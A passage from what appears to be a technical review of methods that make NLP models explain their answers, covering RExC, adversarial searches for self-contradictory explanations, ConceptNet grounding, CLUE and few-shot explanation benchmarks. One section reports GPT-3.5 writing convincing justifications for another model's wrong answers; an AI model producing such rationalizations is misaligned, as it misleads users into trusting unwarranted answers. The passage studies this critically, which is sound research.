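A few random draws of z are enough to estimate it. The full objective has two parts, one for selecting words and one for selecting snippets. Writing zᵢ for the choice of word i and sⱼ for the choice of snippet j, training minimises

L₁ = −E₁ + λ₀ Σᵢ zᵢ + λ₁ Σᵢ |zᵢ − zᵢ₊₁|

L₂ = −E₂ + λ₂ Σⱼ sⱼ

L = α · L₁ + (1 − α) · L₂

E₁ and E₂, the lower bounds for the two kinds of selection, reward good answers and explanations. The remaining terms are penalties. The λ₀ term penalises every selected word, because the model could otherwise select the whole input. The λ₁ term penalises every switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words. In the premise, selecting "bicycle race" involves one switch, while selecting "competing" and "race" involves three. The λ₂ term penalises every snippet kept. Majumder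 and colleagues set λ₀ and λ₁ to 1, λ₂ to 0.9 and α to 0.4, all chosen for accuracy.

### Results

Majumder and colleagues compared RExC with WT5 on three text datasets. On two image datasets, VCR and an image version of e-SNLI called e-SNLI-VE, the strongest earlier system was e-UG, the model that Kayser and colleagues had published with the e-ViL benchmark. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | WT5 or e-UG | RExC | Best system without explanations |
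|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 96.1 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| e-SNLI | 92.1 | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 81.0 | 83.6 | 83.7 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 79.5 | 80.8 | 79.5 |
| VCR | 69.8 | 79.5 | 81.6 |

For the explanations, two raters judged each of 250 examples per model and dataset. The e-ViL scores were:

| Dataset | WT5 or e-UG | RExC | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 67.7 | 87.3 | 91.6 |
| e-SNLI | 85.3 | 94.9 | 98.1 |
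| CoS-E v1.11 | 73.0 | 87.4 | 84.8 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 75.6 | 81.8 | 90.6 |
| VCR | 75.1 | 80.9 | 95.8 |

On text tasks, the explanations improved far more than the answers. The clearest examples are in ComVE. Given "Coffee stimulates people" and "Coffee depresses people", both systems picked "Coffee depresses people" as the sentence that makes no sense. The earlier system explained that "Coffee does not depress people", which only denies the sentence. RExC gave a reason, "Coffee contains caffeine and is a popular stimulant", using two facts supplied by COMET.

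The extra facts don't always give a reason for the answer. When asked where a wild bird usually lives, RExC answered "sky" and explained that "A wild bird flies in free sky", which is true but doesn't show that birds live there.

### Knowledge, or knowing what to look up?

RExC differs from WT5 in several ways at once, so Majumder and colleagues removed its parts one at a time and had raters score the explanations again:

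| Version of RExC | ComVE | e-SNLI | CoS-E | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge, no word selection | 66.6 | 82.9 | 65.9 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| Knowledge, no word selection | 67.2 | 83.4 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 76.3 |
| Both, but no snippet selection | 84.4 | 92.8 | 85.0 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| Full model | 87.3 | 94.9 | 87.4 | 81.8 | 80.9 |
| Full model, retrieved knowledge | 62.2 | 87.6 | 79.3 | 78.3 | 78.4 |

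Without knowledge or word selection, RExC scored about the same as e-UG on images and slightly to moderately below WT5 on text. Adding knowledge without word selection raised the scores by 0.5 to 1.2 points, which could easily be chance with 250 explanations per version. Almost all of the improvement on text came when RExC also selected the words to look up. On ComVE, word selection accounts for 20 of the 21 points between the weakest of these versions and the full model. Snippet selection added 1 to 3 points on each dataset.

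The knowledge still matters, because in RExC the selected words influence the explanation only through the snippets that the knowledge model generates for them. An earlier draft of the paper also tested word selection without knowledge, which reached 81.0% accuracy on CoS-E, compared with 80.7% with neither part and 83.5% for the full model. Neither part helps much alone, so the improvement comes from having knowledge about well-chosen words.

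Majumder and colleagues don't say what the version without word selection looks up, so it's unclear how well this shows the value of selecting words. That version probably looked up something, because its accuracy on VCR was 74.5%, almost 5 points above the version without knowledge. It may have sent the whole input to the knowledge model. But COMET generates facts about a single phrase, so two full sentences may be a bad query. In that case, any short phrase might have done nearly as well as the ones RExC learned to select. Looking up random phrases from the input would settle this.

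The last row of the table shows a version that retrieves knowledge instead of generating it. For text, it searches ConceptNet, a database of commonsense facts, and for images, it searches a collection of commonsense statements about scenes. A generated statement may be false, but a database may have no entry for a phrase. In the earlier draft, Majumder and colleagues reported that ConceptNet had no entry for any of the selected phrases in 23% of e-SNLI examples. The version in the table avoids empty results by using the entries whose vectors are closest to the query's, but these aren't necessarily relevant.

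Retrieved knowledge made the explanations worse than having no knowledge only on ComVE, where it scored 62.2 against 66.6. On CoS-E, retrieval scored 79.3, 13 points better than no knowledge and much better than generated knowledge without word selection. Choosing what to look up seems to have mattered more there than whether the facts came from a database or a language model. ComVE may be harder for a database because half of its sentences describe things that don't happen, and few entries record facts such as that detergent cannot dye hair.

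The knowledge model also helped RExC select the important words. In e-SNLI and CoS-E, people had highlighted the words that mattered, so Majumder and colleagues could compare RExC's selections with theirs. On CoS-E, the overlap (an F1 score, which penalises both missed and extra words) was 56.2 for RExC, 52.6 without the knowledge model and 51.9 for the best earlier system. The need to find useful facts seems to have made RExC's selections more like people's.

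### Using the snippets as explanations

The selected snippets are readable sentences, so Majumder and colleagues tested whether the snippets could serve as the explanation without any human-written examples. They removed the explanation writer, trained the rest of the model on answers alone and joined the selected snippets to form the explanation. They call this version zero-shot because it trains on no explanations, although it still trains on all the answers.

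It had higher e-ViL scores than WT5 or e-UG on four of the five datasets, even though both had trained on human explanations. On CoS-E it scored 83.4, just below the human-written explanations. It did worse on the automatic metrics. BERTScore on CoS-E was 38.1 for the snippets and 52.0 for WT5, because a string of short facts looks nothing like the human references.

ComVE was the exception, at 65.8 against WT5's 67.7. For the sentence "You can use detergent to dye your hair", RExC's selected facts include that detergent is a cleaning agent and that bleach is used for dyeing. The reader has to work out from these what is wrong with the sentence. The full model's explanation was that detergent "can clean but cannot dye hair or clothes". Raters seem to have disagreed about whether bare facts were enough. The selected facts received more outright "yes" ratings than WT5's explanations (56.5%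 against 46.2%), but also more outright "no" ratings (16.3% against 11.0%).

Majumder and colleagues also tried showing the snippets next to the full model's explanation. This raised its scores by 0.3 to 1.1 points, but raters often found the result too wordy.

### Does RExC close the gap?

Majumder and colleagues claim that with RExC, users no longer have to give up accuracy to get explanations. The accuracy figures mostly support this claim. RExC is ahead of the best system that gives no explanations on e-SNLI-VE and within 0.2 points of it on the three text datasets. On ComVE, whose test set has 1,000 items, 0.2 points is two items. RExC is clearly behind only on VCR, by 2.1 points. But the systems it matched all date from 2022 or earlier, so these results can't show whether a model that explains its answers would keep up with later ones.

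RExC matched the best system, but learning to explain could still have lowered its accuracy. Its knowledge model, which some competitors may have lacked, could have made up for the loss. The zero-shot version is a better comparison because it uses the same knowledge but never learns to write explanations. The full model was more accurate than this version on all five datasets, by 0.3 to 2.0 points. In this design, at least, learning to explain didn't reduce accuracy and may have helped a little.

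RExC's accuracies on CoS-E are puzzling, though. With no knowledge and no word selection, it scored 80.8%, while Narang and colleagues' T5-Base had scored only 59.4%, even though this version of RExC is built on BART-base, a smaller model. Knowledge can't explain the 21-point gap, because this version used none, and adding it raised accuracy by less than 3 points.

The claim about explanations is harder to assess. The e-ViL scores cover only explanations for correct answers, so nobody scored RExC's explanations for the roughly one-fifth of VCR questions it got wrong. Multiplying by accuracy, as Kayser and colleagues do, would reduce RExC's explanation score on VCR from 80.9 to 64.3.

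These raters also seem to have been generous. They gave e-UG 75.6 on e-SNLI-VE, where Kayser and colleagues' raters had given it 68.9. The difference is larger for the human-written CoS-E explanations: Narang and colleagues' raters had accepted 16% of them, while these raters gave 74.5% an outright "yes". Scores within the study can still be compared, since the same procedure applied to every system, but an 87 here may not be equivalent to an 87 in another study.

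RExC's lead over the human-written explanations on CoS-E, 87.4 to 84.8, is therefore less impressive than it sounds. RExC and human explanations also received almost the same share of "yes" ratings (74.3% and 74.5%) and "no" ratings (2.1% and 1.8%). The lead comes entirely from the middle of the scale, where the scores imply that RExC received more "weak yes" ratings and fewer "weak no" ratings.

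The human score of 98.1 on e-SNLI contains an error. Raters gave 94.1% "yes" and 2.7% "no", and even if all the rest were "weak yes", the score would be only 96.2. If those shares are right, RExC's 94.9 is closer to the human level than the published scores show.

### Checks on faithfulness

Majumder and colleagues checked whether RExC's explanations are faithful using two tests from Wiegreffe and colleagues. One adds noise to the input and checks whether the answers and explanations break down at about the same noise level. The other hides the parts of the input that matter most for the explanation and checks whether the answers suffer, then hides the parts that matter most for the answer and checks whether the explanations suffer. RExC passed both tests on all five datasets. Majumder and colleagues describe passing as a necessary condition for faithfulness, which an unfaithful model could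 also meet.

In a separate test of the selected words, Majumder and colleagues found that removing them from e-SNLI inputs lowered accuracy by 45 points, while keeping only those words lowered it by 8. Their slides list drops of 11 points for removing random words and 31 for keeping only random words, so RExC clearly selects informative words. But a model that had never selected these words would also do badly without them, because nobody can tell whether the premise entails the hypothesis once "bicycle race" and "riding bikes" are missing. The test is therefore better evidence of which words the task requires than of how RExC uses them.

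RExC's final layer also receives the original input and could predict "entailment" from that alone. Swapping the explanations, as Kumar and Talukdar did with NILE, would test more directly whether the prediction depends on them.

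## Whether external knowledge makes explanations consistent, correct and useful, 2020 to 2026

RExC's raters judged each explanation on its own, so they could not see when a model contradicted itself across explanations. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear case in WT5-Base. Given the premise "A man is riding his dirt bike through the air in the desert" and the hypothesis "A man is on a motorbike", the model answered "entailment" and explained that a dirt bike is a motorbike. For the same premise and the hypothesis "The man is riding a motorbike", it answered "contradiction" and explained that a dirt bike is not a motorbike.

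One of these explanations must be false, and a database entry for dirt bikes would show which one. But a true explanation can still be unfaithful, as with the model that relied on the word "sleeping". Outside knowledge can therefore make explanations more accurate and more consistent with each other without making them more faithful.

### Searching for contradictions

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, devised an automatic search for such pairs. It keeps one part of the input fixed and changes the rest. For inference, the premise stays and the hypothesis changes. The attack has four steps:

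1. Train a second model, the reverse explainer, to read a premise and an explanation and write the hypothesis that goes with them.
2. Take an explanation from the model under attack and use rules to write statements that contradict it.
3. Give the reverse explainer the original premise and one of these statements, and let it write a new hypothesis.
4. Give the premise and the new hypothesis to the model under attack, and check whether its explanation matches one of the contradictory statements word for word.

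In the dirt-bike case, the contradictory statement is "A dirt bike is not a motorbike". The reverse explainer turns this statement into the second hypothesis, and WT5 gives the same statement as its explanation for that hypothesis.

The original rules for step 2 either delete a "not" or move the content of an explanation into a template for a different label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously", which explains a contradiction, becomes "Eat implies sleep", which would explain an entailment. These changes make the explanations less grammatical, but the reverse explainer usually wrote a sensible hypothesis anyway.

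Camburu and colleagues ran their attack on the explain-then-predict attention model released with e-SNLI. Starting from 9,824 test examples, they found 540 different pairs of contradictory explanations. They read 100 of these and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. At that rate, about 443 of the pairs are valid, equal to 4.51% of the number of test examples. They had also searched for contradictions by hand in three separate experiments and found none. The true number is probably higher than the attack suggests, because step 4 misses any contradiction worded differently from those it checks for.

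A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but doesn't identify the fault. Suppose a model answers two questions about the same picture, and its explanations disagree about whether there is a dog. If the model detected the dog while processing only one of the questions, both explanations could be faithful and the fault would be in its vision. The test also misses consistent errors, so a model whose explanations always stated that dirt bikes are not motorbikes would pass.

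### A faster search, using ConceptNet

The original attack took 10 days to run on WT5-Base and e-SNLI, because its templates generated 24 million contradictory statements to try. Jang and colleagues replaced the templates with rules that don't depend on the dataset. These rules add or remove a "not", swap an adjective or adverb for its antonym in ConceptNet, or replace the last noun with an unrelated one. ConceptNet has mistakes, such as listing "man" as an antonym of "person", and the team had to exclude a few of these by hand.

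The new attack tried only 88,000 statements and took 40 minutes, but had a higher success rate. It found at least one contradiction for 12.88% of test examples, against 2.19% for the original attack on the same model. Both figures include a deduction for unnatural hypotheses.

NILE did much better than WT5 on e-SNLI, with an attack success rate of 3.13%. On the three-choice version of CoS-E, the attack keeps the question and the right answer but changes the two wrong choices. Its success rates there were 0.95% against WT5 and 0.42% against CAGE. After one such change, WT5 generated an explanation that people who admit their mistakes "act irresponsibly".

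Jang and colleagues conclude that better explanations aren't necessarily more consistent, because on CoS-E raters preferred WT5's explanations to CAGE's, but the attack found more contradictions in WT5's. This evidence is thin, since the CoS-E test set has about 950 questions and the counts are roughly nine contradictions for WT5 and four for CAGE. On e-SNLI, where the numbers are far larger, NILE had better ratings and also fewer contradictions.

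### Adding facts to the input

Their remedy is to look up facts about the input in ConceptNet and append them to it. ConceptNet stores facts as triples, such as (dirt bike, IsA, motorcycle). For each entity in the fixed part of the input, the method finds every triple that contains the entity and gives it a score:

s = w · N / N_r

Here w is the weight that ConceptNet assigns to the triple, and N_r is the number of retrieved triples with the same relation. N is a total that is the same for every triple of that entity, so the ranking depends on w / N_r, which favours rare relations. If "dirt bike" had ten "RelatedTo" triples of weight 2 and one "IsA" triple of weight 1, the "IsA" triple would rank first, with a w / N_r of 1 against 0.2 for each of the others. This makes sense because knowing what something is usually helps more than knowing that it is vaguely related to something else.

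The method keeps the best triple for each entity, turns it into a short sentence and adds it after the word "Context:". For the dirt-bike premise, it selects three triples: a dirt bike is a motorcycle, air has oxygen, and "desert" is a manner of leaving (the ConceptNet triple is for the verb, but the premise uses the noun). With these additions, WT5 labels both hypotheses "entailment" and gives the same explanation for both.

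The table shows the attack's success rate in per cent and the e-ViL score, here on a scale from 0 to 1, without and with the added facts:

| Model and dataset | Attack success, without | With | e-ViL, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILE, e-SNLI | 3.13 | 2.42 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WT5-Base, e-SNLI | 12.88 | 11.45 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| CAGE, CoS-E | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| WT5-Base, CoS-E | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

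All the changes are in the right direction, but most are small. CAGE's fall is only about three questions, from four to one, though it looks large. WT5's fall on CoS-E is a single question. Oddly, Jang and colleagues mark both of these falls as statistically significant, but not WT5's fall on e-SNLI, which is about 140 examples.

They also report that the added facts defended 58% of the examples on which the attack had succeeded, meaning that it could no longer find a contradiction for them. This is hard to reconcile with WT5's result on e-SNLI, where the success rate fell by only about a ninth. New contradictions explain only part of the difference, since on average they made up 20% of the contradictory examples that remained. Suppose the attack originally succeeded on 100 examples and now succeeds on 89. If 20% of those 89 are new, about 71 are left over from before, so the facts defended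 about 29 of the original 100. If the facts had defended 58, then 47 of the 89 would have to be new, which is more than half. The two percentages may fit some of the other models, but they can't both hold for WT5 on e-SNLI, where the fall from 12.88% to 11.45% is the better guide to what the method achieved.

It's also unclear how much the content of the facts matters. Without them, NILE explained one answer by saying that a dog is a bird. It stopped once the input included the fact that a dog is distinct from a cat. Jang and colleagues suggest that the model inferred from this that dogs differ from other animals too. But the attack counts only exact matches, so any addition that changed the model's wording could have had the same effect. Appending random facts instead would show whether the content mattered.

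Other facts did not help. For a premise about a family with waves lapping at their feet, the method selected the triple (feet, HasA, fingerprints). WT5 then explained both that the waves imply the family is at the beach and that they imply it is not.

WT5's higher e-ViL score on e-SNLI is more reliable than most ratings of this kind. In a first round, many crowdworkers clicked "yes" for nearly everything, and their agreement on CoS-E was barely above chance. The team then hid two explanations with obvious ratings in each batch of ten, and discarded the batch if the worker got either wrong. Agreement rose from 0.06 to 0.34 on CoS-E and from 0.35 to 0.46 on e-SNLI, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

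These measurements don't assess faithfulness. In the dirt-bike example, the second label changed from "contradiction" to "entailment", so the additions influenced the answer, but this doesn't show whether WT5 used the fact about motorcycles. One could test this by replacing that fact with a false one, such as that a dirt bike is a kind of bicycle, and checking whether the label and the explanation change together.

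### Language models explaining with retrieved facts

Larger language models can write explanations from a prompt, without training on thousands of human-written ones, and the prompt can include retrieved facts. In *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks*, Mishra, Rahman and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-3.5, prompting it to explain the answers of another model, QA-GNN, which is smaller and uses ConceptNet to answer multiple-choice questions.

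Their system retrieves facts from ConceptNet about the question and the answer choices, then uses RoBERTa to select the best five for each choice. The prompt to GPT-3.5 contains the question, QA-GNN's answer, these facts and several worked examples that the researchers wrote. Each example includes an explanation that supports the chosen answer and gives reasons why the other choices are wrong, and GPT-3.5 writes an explanation of the same kind.

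For 250 questions from CommonsenseQA, three crowdworkers each chose between GPT-3.5's explanation and the human-written one from ECQA. According to the paper, they preferred GPT-3.5's explanation 67.2% of the time and the human one 37.8%. These figures add up to 105%, so at least one is wrong. If the first is right, 32.8% would fit for the second. The workers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance. They found GPT-3.5's explanations more informative and more convincing about the wrong choices, but also more repetitive.

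This is weak evidence of the retrieved facts' value. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration* had earlier found that people preferred GPT-3's explanations, written without retrieved facts, to those in ECQA 45.7% of the time. The later study added retrieved facts, but it also used a newer model and explanations that argued against the wrong choices. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the newer model may account for some of the gain. They found that up to 80.4% of the explanations contained at least one statement based on outside knowledge. But when workers rated each explanation by itself, they were neutral to slightly negative about how much new information the ones for CommonsenseQA offered. In the final version of 2024, Mishra and colleagues describe the human explanations as knowledge-guided too, so the comparison is an even weaker test of grounding.

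A preference for an explanation also doesn't show that it is correct. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible people found answers to commonsense questions. On average, the ratings rose when people read a model's argument for an answer and fell when they read its argument against. The arguments swayed people even though they had plenty of their own experience to check them against. Ratings from language models shifted in the same way.

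In a separate test, Mishra and colleagues studied explanations of wrong answers with 22 co-workers at their company's research lab. Each participant answered 15 questions and then saw QA-GNN's answer with GPT-3.5's explanation. QA-GNN's answers were right about 66% of the time for half of the participants and about 90% of the time for the others. Those who saw more mistakes had less confidence in the explanations, and rated them lower even when they agreed with the answer. The study was small, but their reaction was sensible, because GPT-3.5 had produced justifications for wrong answers as readily as for right ones, so its explanations gave little reason to believe an answer.

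The paper calls this "faithful" rationalization, meaning that GPT-3.5 justifies whatever QA-GNN predicted. This is almost the opposite of faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, because GPT-3.5 gets no information about how QA-GNN reached its answer.

As a safeguard, the team had GPT-3.5 answer each question five times before explaining anything. If its most common answer differed from QA-GNN's, the system either gave no explanation or showed a standard message. This kept the system from explaining 187 of QA-GNN's 321 wrong answers on CommonsenseQA and 110 of its 155 wrong answers on a set of school science questions. Judging the safeguard would also require knowing how many right answers it left unexplained. The paper acknowledges that users who rarely see a bad explanation may trust the system more than it deserves.

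### Explaining why the evidence conflicts

In fact-checking, the model works from documents that may disagree. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method that explains why a model is unsure about a claim. The model takes a claim and two or three passages of evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither.

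CLUE first measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its three answer probabilities:

u = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

If the probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%, u is 0.39. If all three are equal, it reaches its maximum of 1.10.

CLUE next finds the phrases behind the uncertainty. Language models have components called attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on each other word. CLUE picks the last-layer head that matters most for the answer and uses its attention scores to find strongly linked pairs of phrases, either one from the claim and one from a passage, or one from each of two passages. GPT-4o then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE puts the three most important pairs into the prompt, and the model writes its verdict followed by an explanation of how these agreements and conflicts affect its certainty. A second version of CLUE also reduces the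 model's attention to everything outside the selected phrases while it writes.

The baseline prompted the same model to point out supporting and conflicting phrases by itself. Both methods had all the evidence, so the experiment tests only the effect of guiding the model on what to look at in it. Similarly, in RExC, adding knowledge did little until the model also selected the words to look up.

CLUE is one of the few grounding methods whose developers measured faithfulness directly. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the input and recorded how much each one changed the model's uncertainty and whether the explanation mentioned it. If the explanations reflect what makes the model uncertain, they should mention the influential words more often. With the ordinary prompt, the correlation between influence and mention was negative for all three models on both datasets, from −0.03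 to −0.13. With the stronger version of CLUE, it was positive in every case, from 0.02 to 0.10. Even a correlation of 0.10 is very weak, and it concerns the model's uncertainty rather than its verdict. CLUE's explanations also mentioned at most 44% of the phrase pairs the model was instructed to discuss.

The human ratings are weaker evidence for CLUE than they first appear. Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from each of CLUE's two versions and one from the ordinary prompt. Sun and colleagues report that a CLUE explanation came first for overall quality 67.8% of the time, about twice as often as one from the ordinary prompt, but random ranking would have produced 66.7%. CLUE did somewhat better than chance on helpfulness (73.0%) and on avoiding repetition (76.2%), and both versions had better average ranks than the ordinary prompt. Of the two versions, raters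 slightly preferred the one with lower faithfulness scores.

### What people do with evidence and explanations

Rankings like these don't show whether an explanation helps people make better decisions. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 crowdworkers, using explanations that included CLUE's.

Each participant saw eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, with a language model's verdict on each and its certainty as a percentage. The verdict was right for half the claims. One group also saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, written with CLUE, and another saw an explanation of the verdict. The researchers had lightly edited both kinds of explanation. The third group got only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open two evidence documents. They then chose whether to use the model's verdict or do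 more research.

In early trials, the team asked participants whether each claim was true, but participants often read the documents and ignored the model. The team therefore changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

The results, in per cent, were:

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
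| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 55 | 57 | 83 |
| Based the decision on the evidence | 64.8 | 71.0 | 67.8 |
| Based the decision on the explanation | 59.5 | 61.4 | 34.4 |

Participants in all three groups were about twice as likely to use a right verdict as a wrong one. The explanations made no statistically significant difference to this, although people said they used them and rated them more helpful than the bare restatement. People given a real explanation were much less likely to open every document. They may have used the explanation as a summary to save time, and this didn't measurably harm their decisions on these eight claims. The study was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so the 7-point gap in using wrong verdicts between those who read about the verdict and those who read about the uncertainty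 could still be real.

CLUE's explanations were meant to make people more careful about doubtful verdicts, but they didn't clearly do so, perhaps partly because they are hard to follow. One explanation concerned the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. A headline in the evidence denied that a professor had ever said this. The explanation first counted the headline as evidence against the claim, then counted some words from the same headline, "will 'never generate' the energy invested", as evidence for it. The model may well respond to the words in this way, but that gives a reader little reason to believe or doubt the claim. One participant found the AI "very contradictory and confused" on some of the claims.

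Participants most often said they relied on the evidence, and only three of the 208 never opened a document. Warren and colleagues conclude that evidence mattered most to participants, but every group had it, so the experiment can't show how much it improved their decisions. The nearest comparison is an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025). According to Warren and colleagues, it found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed sources. Those participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, so seeing a reputable name may have affected them more than the source's contents.

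In the fact-checking study, the researchers left source names off the documents so that people's opinions of particular outlets would not affect the results. Participants complained about this, and some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style. Several took statistics as a good sign, which the writer of a misleading document could easily exploit.

Participants who trusted the model more tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). The paper's correlation between trust and following the model's advice is harder to interpret, because it is 0.43 across all participants but negative within each of the three groups. That pattern is very unlikely when the groups hardly differ on either measure.

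With the documents, people could check whether an explanation matched the evidence, and some reported finding errors in the model's logic this way. But the documents could not show whether the model had used them to reach its answer. It could have recognised a well-known claim, answered from memory, and still written an explanation that quoted both documents accurately.

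## Learning to explain from a few dozen examples, from 2021

WT5 could learn to explain from 100 explanations, but it also trained on the labels of all the other e-SNLI examples. Someone starting on a new task usually has neither labels nor explanations. In 2021, Marasović and colleagues tested how well a model could learn to both answer and explain from 48 examples. Researchers call this few-shot learning, whether they train the model on the examples or place them in its prompt.

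### The FEB benchmark

Marasović and colleagues built a benchmark called FEB (Few Explanations Benchmark) from e-SNLI, ECQA, ComVE and SBIC. They left out CoS-E because its explanations were too noisy, and kept only the part of each ECQA explanation that justifies the right answer. The training sets are balanced, with 16 examples for each of e-SNLI's three labels and 24 for each of the two labels in ComVE and SBIC. In early trials, 48 examples were enough for a model to do at least slightly better than guessing on every task.

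A model's score can change a lot depending on which 48 examples it is trained on. FEB therefore uses 60 random splits per task, each with 48 training examples and 350 test examples, and reports the average score. The learning rate and other settings stay the same throughout, because tuning them would require extra labelled examples.

For the human ratings, the team took six correctly answered examples from each split, or 360 explanations per model and task. Three raters scored each explanation on the e-ViL scale.

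### Three ways to word the task

Before being trained to explain, T5 had learned to fill in blanks in ordinary text and to do a range of labelled tasks. Marasović and colleagues expected T5 to learn more from 48 examples if they resembled its earlier training, and compared three formats.

In the infilling format, the input contains two blanks joined by "because". The model fills the first with the answer and the second with the explanation. The T5-style format copies the layout of the most similar task in T5's earlier training. For e-SNLI this was MultiNLI, so the input begins with "explain nli", as in WT5. The question format turns every task into a short question. In this format, the coffee example from ComVE becomes:

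- **Input:** `explain what is more nonsensical? choice1: Coffee stimulates people choice2: Coffee depresses people`
- **Target:** `choice2 because coffee contains caffeine`

The answer comes first in all three formats, so these are predict-then-explain models.

For the question format, the team mainly used UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with further training on many question-answering datasets. The models in this comparison had about 200 million parameters. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

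| Format | Model | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE | SBIC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infilling | T5 | 75.1 | 27.6 | 49.0 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| T5-style | T5 | 79.2 | 38.3 | 55.9 | 65.1 | 59.6 |
| Question | T5 | 77.9 | 36.5 | 54.5 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Question | UnifiedQA | 75.0 | 41.4 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 62.8 |
| Random guessing | | 33.3 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 38.3 |

Marasović and colleagues recommend the question format with UnifiedQA, which had the best average. The format doesn't explain all of the gain, because plain T5 averaged 59.0% across the four scores when given similar questions, slightly below the T5-style format. The rest of the gain came with UnifiedQA's extra training and was mostly in the ComVE score.

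Small changes in wording could still make a large difference. On e-SNLI, UnifiedQA scored 40.7% with the two sentences unmarked and 75.0% with "premise:" and "hypothesis:" before them. Listing the possible labels as well lowered the score to 69.3%. On ComVE, yes-or-no questions such as "is choice2 more nonsensical?" left accuracy near 50% whatever else the team added.

T5's earlier training had also taught it more about some of these tasks than 48 examples could. That training included MultiNLI, which uses the same three labels as e-SNLI, so it probably accounts for much of T5's 79.2% on e-SNLI. Explanations are a better test of few-shot learning, because T5's earlier tasks didn't require them.

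### Larger models explain better

The team next tried larger models, using the T5-style format for e-SNLI and the question format for the other tasks. They also tested GPT-3, which has about 175 billion parameters, by placing 28 to 45 of the training examples in its prompt. The table compares GPT-3 with the largest models they fine-tuned, which have about 3 billion parameters (3B). Accuracy is in per cent and plausibility is out of 100:

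| Task | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, GPT-3 | Plausibility, 3B | Plausibility, GPT-3 | Plausibility, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 87.4 | 65.4 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| ECQA | 65.9 | 60.6 | 34.2 | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| ComVE | 89.0 | 74.0 | 33.4 | 42.2 | 77.2 |
| SBIC | 71.7 | 74.2 | 64.2 | 72.7 | 79.8 |
| Average | 78.5 | 68.6 | 43.4 | 50.6 | 76.3 |

Plausibility rose with size on every task, from an average of 28.5 for the smallest models to 43.4 for the 3B models and 50.6 for GPT-3. GPT-3 was less accurate than the 3B models on three of the four tasks, but its explanations scored higher on all four. Its lead on e-SNLI was less than a point, which could easily be chance.

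The comparison isn't quite even. Testing GPT-3 with a single prompt cost $1,050, so the team didn't search for a better one, whereas they had tried many formats for T5 and UnifiedQA. On the other hand, raters only saw explanations of correct answers, and GPT-3 got fewer answers right, so its explanations may have come from easier examples. Raters also barely agreed about its ECQA explanations (an agreement score of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

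SBIC inflates all the averages. All the models learned to repeat the fixed explanation for inoffensive posts and scored above 92 on them. On offensive posts, the 3B model scored 33.8 and GPT-3 52.6. Counting only the offensive posts for SBIC lowers the four-task averages to 35.8 for the 3B models, 45.6 for GPT-3 and 72.6 for people.

On e-SNLI, larger models weren't much better at explaining entailment. The 770M and 3B models and GPT-3 all scored about 27 on entailment pairs, although GPT-3 reached 66.0 on neutral ones. People also find entailment hard to explain, and their explanations scored 63.5 on entailment pairs and 87.9 on neutral ones.

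### Why BERTScore missed the improvement

The automatic scores give a different picture of these results. BERTScore mostly followed accuracy when the team compared prompt wordings, and it does so again across model sizes. Dividing the reported score by accuracy gives roughly the average BERTScore for correct answers, which is the part that concerns the explanations. On e-SNLI, the numbers are:

| Model | Accuracy | Reported BERTScore | BERTScore ÷ accuracy | Human plausibility |
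|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0.2 billion) | 79.2 | 71.3 | 0.900 | 16.7 |
| Large (0.8 billion) | 84.8 | 76.6 | 0.903 | 32.7 |
| 3B | 87.4 | 79.1 | 0.905 | 41.6 |
| GPT-3 | 65.4 | 59.8 | 0.914 | 42.4 |

From the base model to the 3B model, human-rated plausibility more than doubled, but the ratio of reported BERTScore to accuracy rose by only 0.005. The reported BERTScore rose by 7.8 points, but the higher accuracy alone would have raised it by 7.4 points if the ratio had stayed at 0.900, so almost none of the increase reflects better explanations. The score is even more misleading for GPT-3, which scored 19 points below the 3B model even though raters found the two models' explanations about equally plausible.

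Many later few-shot papers report only automatic scores for their final models' explanations, so readers should first compare a rise in BERTScore on FEB with the rise in accuracy.

### Self-training with two teachers

A new task may come with few explanations but plenty of unlabelled inputs, which self-training uses. A teacher model learns from the labelled examples and labels the rest. A student model learns from the teacher's output and becomes the next teacher. This repeats until results stop improving.

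If the first teacher is weak, its mistakes pass to the student. Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023), in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, argued that learning to answer and explain together is especially hard with few examples. They therefore trained a separate T5-Base model for each factor of p(y | x) · p(e | x, y):

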